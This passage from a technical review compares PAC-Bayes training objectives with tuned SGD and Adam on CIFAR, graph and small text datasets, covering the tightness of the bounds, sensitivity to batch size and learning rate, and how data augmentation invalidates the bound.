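| Sub-Gaussian, two stages | 78.5% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one scale per layer | 85.5% | 88.3% | 87.6% |

The advantage over the older bounded-loss objectives is 6 to 7 points for the smallest network and about 2 for the largest. Not all of this is due to the new bound. The bounded-loss runs had 100 passes over the data and no second stage. Ordinary training by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached only 80.5% on the nine-layer network, also well below 85.5%, so their whole training recipe was weaker. (Zhang and colleagues also list 83.5% for the weighted sum on this network, where the source gives 80.1%.)

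The comparison with the sub-Gaussian bound is fairer, since only the bound changes. On the nine-layer network, the sub-Gaussian bound was 5.17 and barely changed during training, although an untrained network has a test loss of only 2.30. The first stage therefore learned almost nothing, and the second stage started without useful noise levels. The tighter bound led to a lower test error here, as it did for García-Pérez and colleagues, because the looser one kept the network too close to the prior.

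Ordinary training with tuned regularisers is a harder baseline to beat. Zhang and colleagues searched over learning rate, momentum, weight decay and added noise for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while their method used the Adam optimiser with a fixed learning rate. The table gives test accuracies without data augmentation.

| Network | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, PAC-Bayes | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, PAC-Bayes |
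|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 90.2% | 89.7% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| VGG19 | 90.2% | 90.5% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| ResNet18 | 89.9% | 89.3% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| ResNet34 | 90.0% | 90.9% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 91.8% | 91.5% | 74.0% | 72.2% |

SGD does better in six of the ten comparisons and the PAC-Bayes method in four, with an average difference close to zero. Zhang and colleagues selected the SGD settings by test accuracy because the CIFAR datasets have no separate validation set. This slightly inflates the SGD figures, so the comparison, if anything, favours SGD.

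The more practical benefit is that the method needs less tuning. When the batch size grew from 128 to 2,048, SGD lost 2.5 to 6.8 points on VGG13 and ResNet18, while the method with one scale per layer changed by less than half a point. With the method, ResNet18 stayed between 88.3% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10 at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Ordinary training with Adam reached only 81.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, though it kept the weight decay and noise from the earlier search, which may not suit that rate. However, the method became unstable with VGG13 on CIFAR-100 at learning rates above 0.0001.

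Data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images, is a problem for any PAC-Bayes objective because the copies are not independent examples. Zhang and colleagues used it with n set to the size of the augmented data, 128 times the original. This lowers the KL weight by a factor of up to 128 and invalidates the bound. ResNet18 then reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10, the same as Adam and 0.9 points below SGD. The networks trained this way were the most accurate in the study and the least influenced by the bound.

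The method also roughly matched tuned training on small datasets. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of graph network, which classify the nodes of a graph such as papers linked by citations, on five datasets with 20 training nodes per class. The method beat AdamW, a variant of Adam with separate weight decay, in 11 of 20 comparisons, mostly by less than a point. AdamW used the best of 144 hyperparameter settings in each comparison. They also trained a classifier on 100 labelled sentences, using features from the language model BERT. The method's accuracy was 72.5% on a sentiment task, against 72.9% for tuned training, and 64.2% against 62.6% on matching questions with answers. They froze BERT's own weights and trained only one added layer, so the test gives little evidence about fine-tuning a whole language model.
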